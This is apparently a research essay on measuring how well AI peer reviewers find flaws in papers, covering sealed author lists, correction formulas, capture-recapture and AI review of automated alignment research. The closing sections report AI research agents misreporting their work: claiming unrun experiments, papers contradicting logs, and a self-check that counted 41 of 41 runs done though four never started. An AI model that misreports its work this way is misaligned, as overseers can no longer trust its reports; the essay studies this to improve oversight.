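A reviewer can also miss a point for lack of space, as GPT-5.4 did in Kim and colleagues' test when it could make only five criticisms. The panels in Wei and colleagues' study had room for eight reviews, so lack of space is a less convincing explanation for what they missed.

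Combining reviewers seems to work much better for planted errors than for human criticisms. Together, the systems that Litvak tested caught 93 of 100 planted errors, while Claude Opus 4.6 alone caught 59. In the other study, eight models together still missed at least a third of the human criticisms. Models may miss planted errors largely by chance, which more attempts can offset, while all the models may tend to overlook certain kinds of human criticism. This is only a guess, because the two studies cover different fields and use different grading.

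### Comparing the sources

The table includes a sealed list, which nobody has yet used for this purpose.

| Source of known flaws | Are the flaws real? | What it contains too much of | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | They are errors, but checkers thought only 22 of 35 in SPECS worth raising | Contradictions within the text | Mistakes in the research itself |
| Errors confirmed by authors | Almost certainly | Mathematical errors and duplicated images | Flaws that nobody caught or that authors dispute |
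| Weaknesses raised by human reviewers | Usually, though some rest on misreadings | Whatever reviewers habitually complain about | Flaws that people find hard to see |
| Sealed list | Depends on the authors' honesty and judgment | Problems the authors ran into themselves | Flaws the authors don't know about |

A reviewer could do well on flaws from one source and badly on flaws from another, so it would help to test the same reviewer on flaws from every source. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) partly does this, with a test that contains both planted limitations and limitations that people wrote.

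Existing results suggest that AI reviewers are best at finding errors they can expose by comparing two parts of a paper or redoing a calculation. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with long instructions found 79.5% of the numerical errors and 75.6% of the mathematical ones, but only 18.2% of the errors about what cited papers say.

A reviewer has to know or read the other paper to catch that last kind of flaw. Skepthical, which always fetches the cited papers, found 46.7% of these flaws. In machine learning, whose literature the models seem to know better, GPT-5.5 found 57.8% without fetching anything. The AAAI system's trouble with significance errors fits the same pattern, because judging a contribution also requires knowledge of other work.

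Omissions are even harder to catch, because neither the paper nor its references contain the missing information. They were the only errors that every system missed in Litvak's test. AI reviewers may also miss wrong experimental designs, but there is too little evidence to tell. SPOT has only two such errors, and the mathematical papers that dominate WithdrarXiv have few.

### What a sealed list would add

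The researchers who built these tests deliberately excluded flaws that a reader can't see. Xi and colleagues required every planted error to be detectable from the text. Son and colleagues removed errors that depended on outside data or code, and Zhang and Abernethy removed bugs and unreliable raw data. This was sensible for a test of reading, but it means none of the tests contains a failed run that a paper's authors left out.

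Sealed lists could supply real flaws of this kind that no one has published. If graders keep the lists private, a model can't have seen these flaws in training. Authors could also mark which entries are core flaws, so that a grader could calculate recall for those alone. A large conference could supply enough of them. If authors disclosed one core flaw in each of 1% of the papers reviewed at AAAI, a grader would have about 230, more than twice the number of errors in SPOT.

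It would be unfair to expect an AI reviewer to name a failed run that left no trace in the paper. Authors should note where the evidence for each flaw is, and graders should report recall separately for flaws that a reader could establish from the paper and flaws that a reader could only suspect. For the second group, graders could give credit for asking the right question. For example, if a paper doesn't mention tuning, a reviewer can't discover that the team tuned its own method far more than the rival, but it can ask how many settings the team tried for each method. A truthful answer would expose the flaw.

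## How errors in the authors' list distort a reviewer's score

To score a reviewer against a sealed list, a grader has to decide which of the reviewer's criticisms match an entry on the list and what to do with the rest. The proposal's third premise is that graders can do this matching reliably. Even if they can, gaps and mistakes in the list will distort the score.

The invented paper's authors know about seven (A to G) of its ten weaknesses. Suppose they list only six, A to F, because the supervisor would rather not mention G. Of the AI reviewer's eight criticisms, three are on the list (A, B and D), one is real but unlisted (H) and four are misreadings.

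| | Against the authors' list | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 3/8 = 38% | 4/8 = 50% |
| Recall | 3/6 = 50% | 4/10 = 40% |

The reviewer looks less accurate than it is, but more thorough.

### Why the two errors run in opposite directions

Precision falls because a grader who relies only on the list counts H as a mistake. The number of criticisms is eight whatever the list contains, so omitting a real weakness from it can lower precision but never raise it.

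Recall can move either way. A reviewer's true recall is the average of its success on listed and unlisted weaknesses, weighted by how many there are of each:

$$\frac{4}{10} = \frac{6}{10}\times\frac{3}{6} + \frac{4}{10}\times\frac{1}{4}$$

The reviewer finds half of the listed weaknesses but only a quarter of the unlisted ones, and the list-based score counts only the listed ones. The score therefore overstates recall whenever a reviewer finds a larger share of the listed weaknesses than of the unlisted ones. This is likely if authors and AI reviewers both tend to notice the most visible weaknesses.

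Scoring against the list understates both the recall and the precision of the paper's other AI reviewer, which finds D, H, I and J. Its measured recall is only 1/6 (17%).

A short list of weaknesses can still measure recall accurately. If authors listed three of their paper's ten weaknesses at random, the average recall over many papers would be right. A much longer list could overstate recall if the weaknesses it left out were mainly the ones AI reviewers find hardest to spot.

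### Mistaken entries

Authors can also list weaknesses that aren't real. Suppose they add a seventh entry because they wrongly suspect an error in a calculation. If the AI reviewer doesn't mention it, recall falls from 3/6 to 3/7, or 43%. But if one of the reviewer's misreadings is the same objection, the grader counts a match, and recall rises to 4/7 (57%) and precision to 4/8. That precision is correct, but only because the false criticism the grader accepted offsets a true one it rejected.

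Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows how much depends on whether the two sides make the same mistakes. Foody simulated a classifier that sorts 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, and gets 80% of each class right. The reference standard was wrong about 10% of each class. These are the resulting scores:

| Reference standard | Recall | Precision |
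|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80% | 31% |
| Errors unrelated to the classifier's | 50% | 35% |
| Errors shared with the classifier | 94% | 65% |

Errors in the authors' list have a large effect on a reviewer's score because positive cases are rare. A 10% error rate turns 90 of the 900 negative cases into apparent positives, almost as many as there are real positives.

Nobody can count the things that aren't wrong with a paper, so an AI reviewer can't be graded on a fixed set of cases. But its score would still be inflated if it made the same mistakes as the authors' list. Shared mistakes are especially likely if authors ask a chatbot to help write the list and the reviewer runs on the same model, so authors should write their lists without AI.

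*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, distinguishes three properties of a reference standard that people often confuse: whether it is independent of the test, whether it is accurate, and whether it measures what researchers claim it measures. Sealing the authors' list before the review guarantees only its independence.

Medical researchers have formulas for correcting a test's scores when the reference standard is imperfect. But according to *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, these formulas work only if the reference standard's accuracy is known and its errors are independent of the test's. Neither condition is likely to hold for a sealed list, but author ratings are easier to correct.

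### Correcting author ratings

Suppose a reviewer makes 100 criticisms, 70 of them valid. Authors accept 80% of the valid criticisms (56) and wrongly accept 10% of the 30 invalid ones (3). They accept 59 in all, so the reviewer's precision appears to be 59% instead of 70%.

The share of valid criticisms that authors accept is their sensitivity, here 0.8. The share of invalid criticisms that they reject is their specificity, here 0.9. The observed share of accepted criticisms combines the valid ones they accept with the invalid ones they fail to reject:

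$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity}\times\text{true} + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{true})$$

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.59 + 0.9 - 1}{0.8 + 0.9 - 1} = \frac{0.49}{0.7} = 70\%$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to AI judges and shows that the bias can raise or lower a score. With the error rates above, authors understate a reviewer's precision when more than a third of its criticisms are valid and overstate it when fewer are. If only 10% were valid, for example, authors would accept 17%. A good reviewer would therefore look worse than it is and a bad one better, so a real gap of 60 percentage points in precision between them would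 appear as 42.

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, a grader could have outside experts judge a sample of the criticisms that authors rated. With 1,000 author ratings and an expert check of 100 valid and 100 invalid criticisms, Lee and colleagues' formula would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 80% in this example. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of sensitivity, so experts should spend any extra time on valid criticisms. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten cases of each kind, to see where more checks would help most.

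The formula treats the experts' verdicts as correct. This is a particular problem for specificity, because experts often disagree about which criticisms are wrong. A grader could measure specificity more directly by adding some criticisms that are certainly false, such as a complaint that a paper lacks an experiment that is in its appendix. Authors should know beforehand that some criticisms are tests.

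The correction can also fail completely:

- If authors accept 60% of valid criticisms and 50% of invalid ones, the denominator is only 0.1, and an error of one point in the observed share moves the answer by ten. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability.
- Too few expert checks can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate rested on three examples, and three of the four corrected percentages came out below zero.
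- The formula can't recover what a judge never detects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of AI conversations in which an automated judge flagged nothing, although people confirmed 23 defects. It also warns against combining error rates measured on different units. A grader shouldn't use authors' error rates on whole reviews to correct their ratings of single criticisms.

Error rates measured on one AI reviewer may not apply to another, because authors are harder on unfavourable reviews. Suppose they accept only 60% of the valid criticisms in a harsh review and 10% of the invalid ones. If 70% of the criticisms are valid, they accept 45% of the total. A grader who assumed that they accept the usual 80% of valid criticisms would estimate that 50% are valid, which is still 20 points too low. The expert check should therefore cover every reviewer in the comparison.

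### Estimating how many flaws nobody listed

Even perfectly corrected ratings give no information about missed weaknesses. It seems possible to estimate how many there are with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. An ecologist catches some fish from a lake, marks them and puts them back, then catches a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, about half of all the fish in the lake probably do.

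On the invented paper, the authors have "marked" six weaknesses. The AI reviewer "catches" four, three of which have marks. If the six marked weaknesses are three quarters of the total, the total is

$$\frac{6 \times 4}{3} = 8$$

The true number is ten. The authors and the reviewer have found seven between them, so the estimate implies that only one is left, when there are three (G, I and J). The estimate is too low because the reviewer is twice as likely to find a weakness the authors listed as one they didn't, while the formula assumes that both kinds are equally likely to be found.

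Estimating the total number of weaknesses doesn't improve the recall figure either. The reviewer found four of an estimated eight weaknesses, which gives a recall of 50%, the same as its recall against the list. The two figures always match when there are two lists, because both calculations assume that the listed weaknesses are typical of all the weaknesses.

The estimate can also be far too high. The other AI reviewer shares only one weakness with the authors' list, which gives 6 × 4 / 1 = 24. A grader therefore can't even treat the result as a minimum without good reason to think that the authors and the reviewer tend to find the same things.

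Small matching errors also change the estimate. If the grader misses one of the first reviewer's three matches, the estimate rises from 8 to 12. If the grader wrongly matches H to something on the list, it falls to 6. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares false matches to the "ghost individuals" that ecologists count when they misidentify an animal. Misreadings also have to be removed before the calculation, because counting all eight criticisms would give an estimate of 16.

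According to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, note that software development doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions, which leads to underestimates. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and one authors' list and one AI review are equivalent to only two.

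Briand, El Emam and colleagues recommend a model in which some defects can be easier to find than others, used with an estimator called the jackknife. For two lists, the simplest jackknife adds half the number of weaknesses that appear on only one list to the total number found. That gives 7 + 4/2 = 9 for the invented paper, which is closer, but one small example can't show that the method would work for research papers.

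Adding more AI reviewers might not reveal what they all miss. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that twenty AI readings missed 57 of 110 known defects, and that forty readings by a wider range of auditors still missed 32. The overlap between the readings could not have revealed those 32, because they appeared in none of them.

### When two criticisms match

Every list-based score depends on a rule for when a criticism and an entry are the same. Kim and colleagues' rule ignores differences in evidence, so two reviewers' complaints that Figure 2 lacks error bars match even if the reviewers quote different sentences from the paper. Neither complaint would match one that colour-blind readers can't read the figure.

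A note such as "small models" is too short for this rule because it could mean the method may fail on large models or the team couldn't afford a fair comparison. Authors should therefore write each entry as a full sentence, naming the affected claim and explaining what is wrong with it.

Partial matches will remain, and the grader should decide before reading any reviews how to count them. If the reviewer's version of D is much vaguer than the authors', recall on the invented paper is 2/6 (33%) under a strict rule and 3/6 (50%) under a lenient one. Publishing both figures would show readers how much the rule affects the score.

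AI models are good at matching a review's comments to known errors when they have a precise answer key. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test with planted errors, three models from different companies voted on whether each review had found each error, and the votes of any two models correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. One of the researchers checked one paper without knowing the models' verdicts and agreed with 127 of 132. In all five disagreements, the models had credited the reviewer with finding an error that the researcher thought it had missed, which raised the detection rate on that paper from 31.1% to 34.8%.

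The models did much worse without a key. When they judged general objections to papers with no planted errors, the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58. AI models are therefore much better at matching criticisms to a list than at deciding whether an unlisted criticism is right.

Even an accurate matcher can make many mistakes when there are many pairs to compare. Kim and colleagues' matcher correctly labelled 92.7% of 164 hand-labelled pairs, including 87.1% of the matches and 96.8% of the non-matches. The invented paper's eight criticisms and six list entries make 48 pairs, of which three match. At those rates, the matcher would find an average of 2.6 of the three real matches and add 1.4 false ones. For a review with 36 criticisms, it would add about seven false matches, which is more than the number of entries on the list.

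Most pairs in a real comparison may be easier to tell apart than the test pairs, which would make the problem smaller. A person can check every match the model proposes, since there will be only a few per paper. But this wouldn't recover the true matches the model missed, so the person should also check a sample of its rejections.

Longer reviews also have more chances of a genuine match. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 covered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised about ICLR papers, while a single human covered 27% of the other humans' points. But a typical GPT-5 review contained 36 concerns, compared with 11 for a human. When the researchers limited each reviewer to the number of weaknesses an average human raises, GPT-5 and the humans covered about the same share. A grader should report recall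 both for the whole review and for a fixed number of criticisms.

The choice of matcher also affects a reviewer's score. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) measured how often reviewers of the same paper make the same point, and the overlap ranged from 10.9% to 14.8% depending on which AI model grouped the criticisms. Two studies that used different matchers could therefore report different recall for equally good reviewers. Within one study, using the same matcher and papers for every reviewer avoids most of this problem.

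### A protocol for the test

These problems suggest the following procedure.

1. **Seal the lists.** At submission, each author separately writes down the paper's weaknesses, under the safeguards for candour described earlier. For each weakness, the author names the claim it affects, where the evidence is and whether it is a core flaw.
2. **Run the AI reviewers.** The grader fixes the model versions, instructions and tools in advance, and gives every reviewer the paper exactly as the authors submitted it.
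3. **Match without knowing the source.** The grader splits the reviews into single criticisms and rewrites them in one format. Two matchers compare them with the list, without knowing which reviewer made a criticism or how serious the authors consider each entry. A third settles disagreements.
4. **Judge the unlisted criticisms.** At least two outside experts, with any facts they need from the authors, decide independently whether each criticism is correct and whether it identifies a core flaw. If there are too many to judge, they take a random sample from each reviewer.
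5. **Calculate the scores.** The grader reports precision and recall for all weaknesses, then again for core flaws alone.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a similar order for testing medical AI. Clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the model's, and evaluators judge both against a reference standard they chose in advance. When the two disagree, an independent second clinician looks at the case.

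In the fourth step, the experts should also see some criticisms that match the authors' list, mixed in with the others. Otherwise they would know that the authors hadn't listed any of the criticisms they were judging, and might be more inclined to reject them. Including matching criticisms also tests the list, because the experts may find that some of its entries aren't real weaknesses.

Mathematical objections deserve the most checking. Zubeldia and colleagues reviewed the objections that leading AI systems had raised to unaltered papers, and judged 30% of the mathematical ones false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. They judged 3% of the general objections false.

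Outside judgment fixes the precision score, because the experts can confirm H. It is tempting to add H to the list as well, but this makes the recall score worse:

| Reference standard | First AI reviewer's recall | Second AI reviewer's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' list (A to F) | 3/6 = 50% | 1/6 = 17% |
| List plus the reviewer's own confirmed criticisms | 4/7 = 57% | 4/9 = 44% |
| List plus both reviewers' confirmed criticisms | 4/9 = 44% | 4/9 = 44% |
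| Ground truth | 4/10 = 40% | 4/10 = 40% |

A reviewer has already found any weakness it adds to the list, so adding H raises the first reviewer's recall without improving its review. Pooling every reviewer's confirmed criticisms works much better here, because it removes the false gap between the two reviewers and leaves both scores only slightly too high.

*PRISM* (2026) uses a pooled list of this kind, though it doesn't draw on what authors know about their own papers, and scores critical and minor flaws separately. The AI system Reviewer2 found 64% of the critical flaws and 47% of the minor ones, compared with 31% and 25% for human reviews. But a pool built only from reviews can't contain a flaw that every reviewer missed, so the grader should publish recall on the sealed list separately from recall on the pool.

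Separate scores for core flaws matter because overall recall can overstate or understate how well a reviewer finds them. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, GPT-5 covered about 33% of the human concerns overall, but 46% of those that another model had classed as essential and only 12% of the minor ones.

The invented paper has one core flaw, J, which the authors don't know about. Without the second AI reviewer in the test, nobody would find J, and the paper would contribute nothing to the core-flaw score. The grader should therefore add up core flaws over all the papers instead of calculating a percentage for each.

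### How many papers are enough

If one paper in ten has a core flaw on its list, we would need about 1,000 papers to collect the 100 or so core flaws required for a useful estimate of recall. Minor weaknesses are more common, but those from the same paper aren't fully independent tests, because a reviewer that misunderstands the paper may miss several at once.

Researchers can correct for this by calculating an effective sample size. If each paper has $k$ weaknesses and the results within a paper have a correlation of $\rho$, then

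$$\text{effective size} = \frac{\text{number of weaknesses}}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With 600 weaknesses from 100 papers and a correlation of 0.2, the effective size is 600 / (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 300.

Running the same reviewer again on the same paper may add even less. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) had an AI auditor look for planted flaws in 24 medical prediction models, three times each. The auditor succeeded in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the researchers counted them as one result and reported a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the success rate.

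Comparing two reviewers takes fewer papers than measuring either one precisely, as long as both review the same papers. Suppose that out of 100 core flaws, both reviewers find 30, the first alone finds 20, and the second alone finds 8. Their recall is 50% and 38%. If these results came from two separate sets of 100 flaws, the difference could easily be luck. But here both reviewers had the same flaws to find, so the grader can ignore those that both found or both missed. Two equally good reviewers would split the remaining 28 at least as unevenly as 20 to 8 only about 4% of the time.

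It is much harder to show that authors and AI reviewers miss different flaws. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* calculates how often an audit could show that a clinician and a model seldom make the same mistake. In its example, even if their errors were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would show this 3% of the time, and an audit of 20,000 cases would show it 60% of the time.

### Keeping the answers secret

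An AI reviewer might see the weaknesses on the authors' list before it is tested. The sealed lists are easy to protect if the grader keeps them offline and uses a matching model whose provider doesn't train on the data. Public reviews, corrections and later versions of the paper are harder to hide, and they may discuss the same weaknesses.

Later versions of a paper cause a second problem, because the authors may already have fixed the weaknesses on the list. Fichtl and colleagues dealt with this by downloading ICLR papers after the conference had announced its decisions but before revised versions appeared. They also turned off web search, which is the safest choice but hinders a reviewer that needs to read other papers to check a citation. Blocking only the sites that hold the paper and its reviews, as Kim and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise for papers that are already public.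 Testing reviewers on unpublished papers would avoid most of the problem.

Answers can also leak in the opposite direction, from an AI reviewer to the authors. If authors copy criticisms from Google's Paper Assistant Tool into their sealed lists, the tool will score too high when the grader tests it later. If they fix every flaw the tool found and then submit the paper, it will score too low, because only the flaws it missed will remain. The grader should ask authors which AI tools they used, and report results separately for papers on which they used any.

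## What the results mean for AI review of AI research

A score from such a test would measure how well an AI reviewer finds flaws in papers whose authors agreed to write those flaws down. The proposal's fourth premise is that the score also predicts how well the reviewer does on papers whose flaws nobody knows. Research by AI systems is a severe test of this premise, because the papers may contain different kinds of flaws and the systems may be unable to say reliably what they did.

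### Why it matters in alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and AI systems have begun to do some of it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project at Anthropic in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, trained a model for about half an hour and received a score on public tests of the fault. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human one on each of the seven. The AI had an advantage because it made about 150 scored attempts per fault, while the researchers could not revise their ideas.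 However, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

The agents produced 1,601 methods, too many for people to check by rerunning them. Chen and colleagues therefore made the agents finish each paper before seeing any results, and an AI monitor rejected papers that did not match the code. But tests rather than reviewers decided whether a method worked, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is harder to check.

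Even this project needed some judgment. The agents were supposed to fix each fault without making the model less capable, and a method failed only if the drop in capability was statistically clear. On a test of following instructions, all ten of the reported methods lowered the model's score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. All ten passed because the test was too small to catch a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. But ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be luck. No test can settle whether they undermine the claim that the methods largely preserve general capability, so a reviewer would have to decide.

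*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could persuade people to trust a dangerous AI system even if none of the AIs doing the research intends any harm. The argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Two examples are deciding what an artificial test of honesty implies about a model's behaviour in the world and combining many uncertain findings into a single estimate of risk.

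They expect AI errors on these tasks to be harder to spot than human ones. A model trained on human approval learns to avoid the mistakes that people notice, so its remaining mistakes are mostly ones people overlook. An AI doing research may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, it might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model being tested that this is a test. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but here people might discover them only after releasing the AI system.

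The argument is mainly theoretical, and Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how common undetected errors would be. One of their examples, though, shows a weakness in grading reviewers paper by paper. In it, ten AI-written papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If each paper independently had a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if the theory has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten papers are wrong if it is, the chance is at least 5%. An AI reviewer could mention the theory as a modest limitation in every review and score well on all ten papers, without anyone noticing that the whole case for safety depended on it.

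The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In an April 2025 essay, he argues that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate, because people can do little more than think about it. He would therefore automate the empirical work first, then use it to test and improve ways of evaluating conceptual work. Automated researchers could, for instance, run thousands of experiments on which flaws AI reviewers miss.

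Carlsmith's optimism depends on AI systems not secretly working against their developers, or on developers finding ways to get good research from them anyway. It also depends on people investing enough time, computing power and staff. Carlsmith points out that we often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research, and that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI, which makes careful review of the finished work more important.

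Both sides agree that experiments are easier to check than concepts. They differ more on how much success in checking experiments would help with checking concepts. Bowkis and colleagues stress that apparently clear-cut experiments contain many small judgment calls, and the capability check in Anthropic's project is a good example.

### Whether AI-written papers have the same flaws

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and state what a good follow-up would have to achieve. Nine AI agents then attempted 15 follow-ups each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check in which GPT-6 Astra compared each paper with its code and logs. In 90 cases the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and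 in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done.

The check was strict because a single violation failed a paper. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, had also written 15 of the papers, and it had the best record of any model, passing on 11 of them. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had. The number of failures therefore depends on the judge. It also depends heavily on the author, since Claude Opus 5 passed on none of its papers and the newer Opus 5.5 passed on four.

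Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had people trace 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four fifths of the unsupported numbers were in the files, but came from a different experiment, measure or run. In one paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. The number appeared 24 times in its files, but the closest match was a configuration setting. A reviewer with only the paper would see nothing odd about such a number.

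A different mix of flaws can change a reviewer's score even if its abilities stay the same. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 80% of errors that are visible in the text and 20% of mismatches between a paper and its records. If 70% of the flaws in human papers are visible in the text and the rest are mismatches, the reviewer's recall on human papers is 62%. If only 30% of the flaws in AI papers are visible in the text, its recall on AI papers is 38%. A grader who knew both mixes could correct for the difference, but the correction would fail if AI authors' errors were also harder to spot within each type, as Bowkis and colleagues expect.

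AI reviewers may also score AI-written papers too highly. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), three AI reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores than matched human-written ones. When people judged the 15 pairs with the largest gaps, they preferred the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the AI-written one 33.3% of the time. Choosing the most extreme pairs makes disagreement more likely, and the models are now old. Still, a test that used only human-written papers could not detect this bias.

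*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a small study from August 2026, is the closest thing to a direct test of the fourth premise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, six days for each, and thousands of dollars of computing. Researchers who had written the original submissions then reviewed the AI's papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They had no inside knowledge of the AI's experiments, but they had spent months on the same questions and knew where it was easy to go wrong.

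AI reviewers had already read the drafts many times and raised many of the same problems as the experts. Kirgis and colleagues pair eight of the experts' core criticisms with passages from the final AI reviews, though some pairs match only loosely. In one pair, the expert objected that the main personality traits in the study looked hand-picked, and the AI review called them "the friendliest possible case". But the AI reviews listed such points among many minor ones, and the agents gave all the points similar weight, adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

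These reviews had good recall of core flaws by the usual measure, yet the papers remained bad. The agents' own reviewer also never recommended acceptance, but because it reviewed only two papers, both bad, we can't tell whether it recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

A larger test would be fairly easy to run, because the papers, code, logs and verdicts from *Into the Unknown* are public. People would first confirm a sample of the integrity failures. Graders could then give several AI reviewers the papers alone and count how many failures each one raised or at least asked about. If the reviewers ranked in the same order as they did on human authors' sealed lists, the lists would be a reasonable guide to which reviewer to use on AI research, even if the scores themselves didn't carry over.

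### Nitpicks and limited checking time

Correct but unimportant criticisms are a nuisance to a human author with one paper. They do more harm when a few people have to check reviews of a lot of AI research.

Suppose AI agents write 100 papers a week, and ten of them have a core flaw. An AI reviewer raises 12 criticisms of each paper, or 1,200 in all, and these include six of the ten core flaws. The people checking the criticisms have 40 hours a week and need ten minutes for each one, slightly more than Kim and colleagues' experts took, so they can check 240, or a fifth of the total. If the reviews don't show which criticisms matter most, they will confirm an average of 1.2 core flaws.

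| Reviews | Criticisms to check | Share checked | Core flaws raised | Core flaws confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 unranked criticisms per paper | 1,200 | 20% | 6 of 10 | 1.2 |
| The same, with perfect recall | 1,200 | 20% | 10 of 10 | 2 |
| Only the three most serious per paper | 300 | 80% | 5 of 10 | 4 |
| The same, with twice as many papers | 600 | 40% | 10 of 20 | 4 |

Putting the serious criticisms first would help more than finding every core flaw, even if the ranking lost one of the six. If the agents write 200 papers in a week, as in the last row, people still confirm only four core flaws, but the number that get through rises from 6 to 16. Bowkis and colleagues add that pressure to review large volumes quickly may make people less careful, which would let even more flaws through.

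People could let the AI authors deal with the criticisms, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study handled them badly. Another AI model could filter the list, which would save time, but it might discard the same serious points that the reviewer underrated.

### More reviewers with the same blind spots

When a reviewer misses a core flaw, people who read its review may trust the paper more than they should. Suppose 10% of papers have a core flaw, and a reviewer finds 60% of core flaws and never reports one that isn't there. After a clean review, the chance that a paper has a core flaw is

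$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9} = 4.3\%$$

If three reviewers each missed 40% of core flaws independently, all three would miss only 6.4% of them, and three clean reviews would reduce the chance that a paper has a core flaw to 0.7%. But if none of the reviewers could see 30% of core flaws, and each independently found six sevenths of the rest, each would still find 60% overall, while three clean reviews would leave a 3.2% chance of a core flaw. Even a hundred clean reviews would barely lower that chance.

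Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, provide evidence that AI reviewers are more alike than human reviewers. They had AI reviewers, including ones running on GPT-5.1 and Claude, review 60 submissions to ICLR 2026. They then used a language model to measure how similar the reviews were in content and wording, on a scale where 1 means identical. Pairs of AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88, compared with 0.81 for pairs of human reviews.

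AI reviews of different papers were also more alike than human ones, by 37% for GPT-5.1 and 18% for Claude, partly because the models reused generic questions. For example, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of about a fifth of the papers. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores.

The effect was smaller in practice. Of the 75,800 reviews that ICLR 2026 received, a detector labelled 21% as fully AI-generated. These reviews had an average similarity across papers of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the others, some of which people had written with AI help.

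Reviewers who write similar reviews don't necessarily miss the same problems. Two reviewers may agree because both are right, or use the same phrases about different problems. But the similarity grew when Baumann and colleagues compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so it doesn't come only from standard summaries. The similarity also fits the finding that eight models together missed at least a third of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

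Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did. This is weak evidence about quality, since human scores help determine those decisions. More worryingly, they found that AI reviewers' scores can rise when a language model rewrites a paper without improving the science. They conclude that today's AI systems should not write reviews until researchers have evaluated them much more rigorously.

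AI authors can be alike too. In Anthropic's project, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy retrained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If that approach had a flaw that AI reviewers also tend to overlook, nearly all the papers on the subject would have the flaw, and the many favourable reviews would make the results look much better supported than they were.

### What an AI author knows about its own work

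An AI author can leave a fuller record than most human authors do, including the code, every command it ran and the results of experiments left out of the paper.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much such records help. It examined two AI research systems for problems such as choosing which experiments to report by looking at their results on the test data. An AI auditor that read only the finished paper judged whether there was a problem correctly 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, though that still left it wrong in about one case in four. For AI research, a grader can therefore obtain much of the privileged knowledge without relying on the author's honesty.

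AI authors' own accounts are less dependable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. The *Into the Unknown* team inspected 64 of their agents' runs and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that it had finished all its experimental runs. The program checked against the list of runs the agent had scheduled rather than its original plan, so it reported 41 of 41 complete although four planned runs had never started. If asked for a list of weaknesses, the agent would probably have left out the missing runs without intending to deceive.

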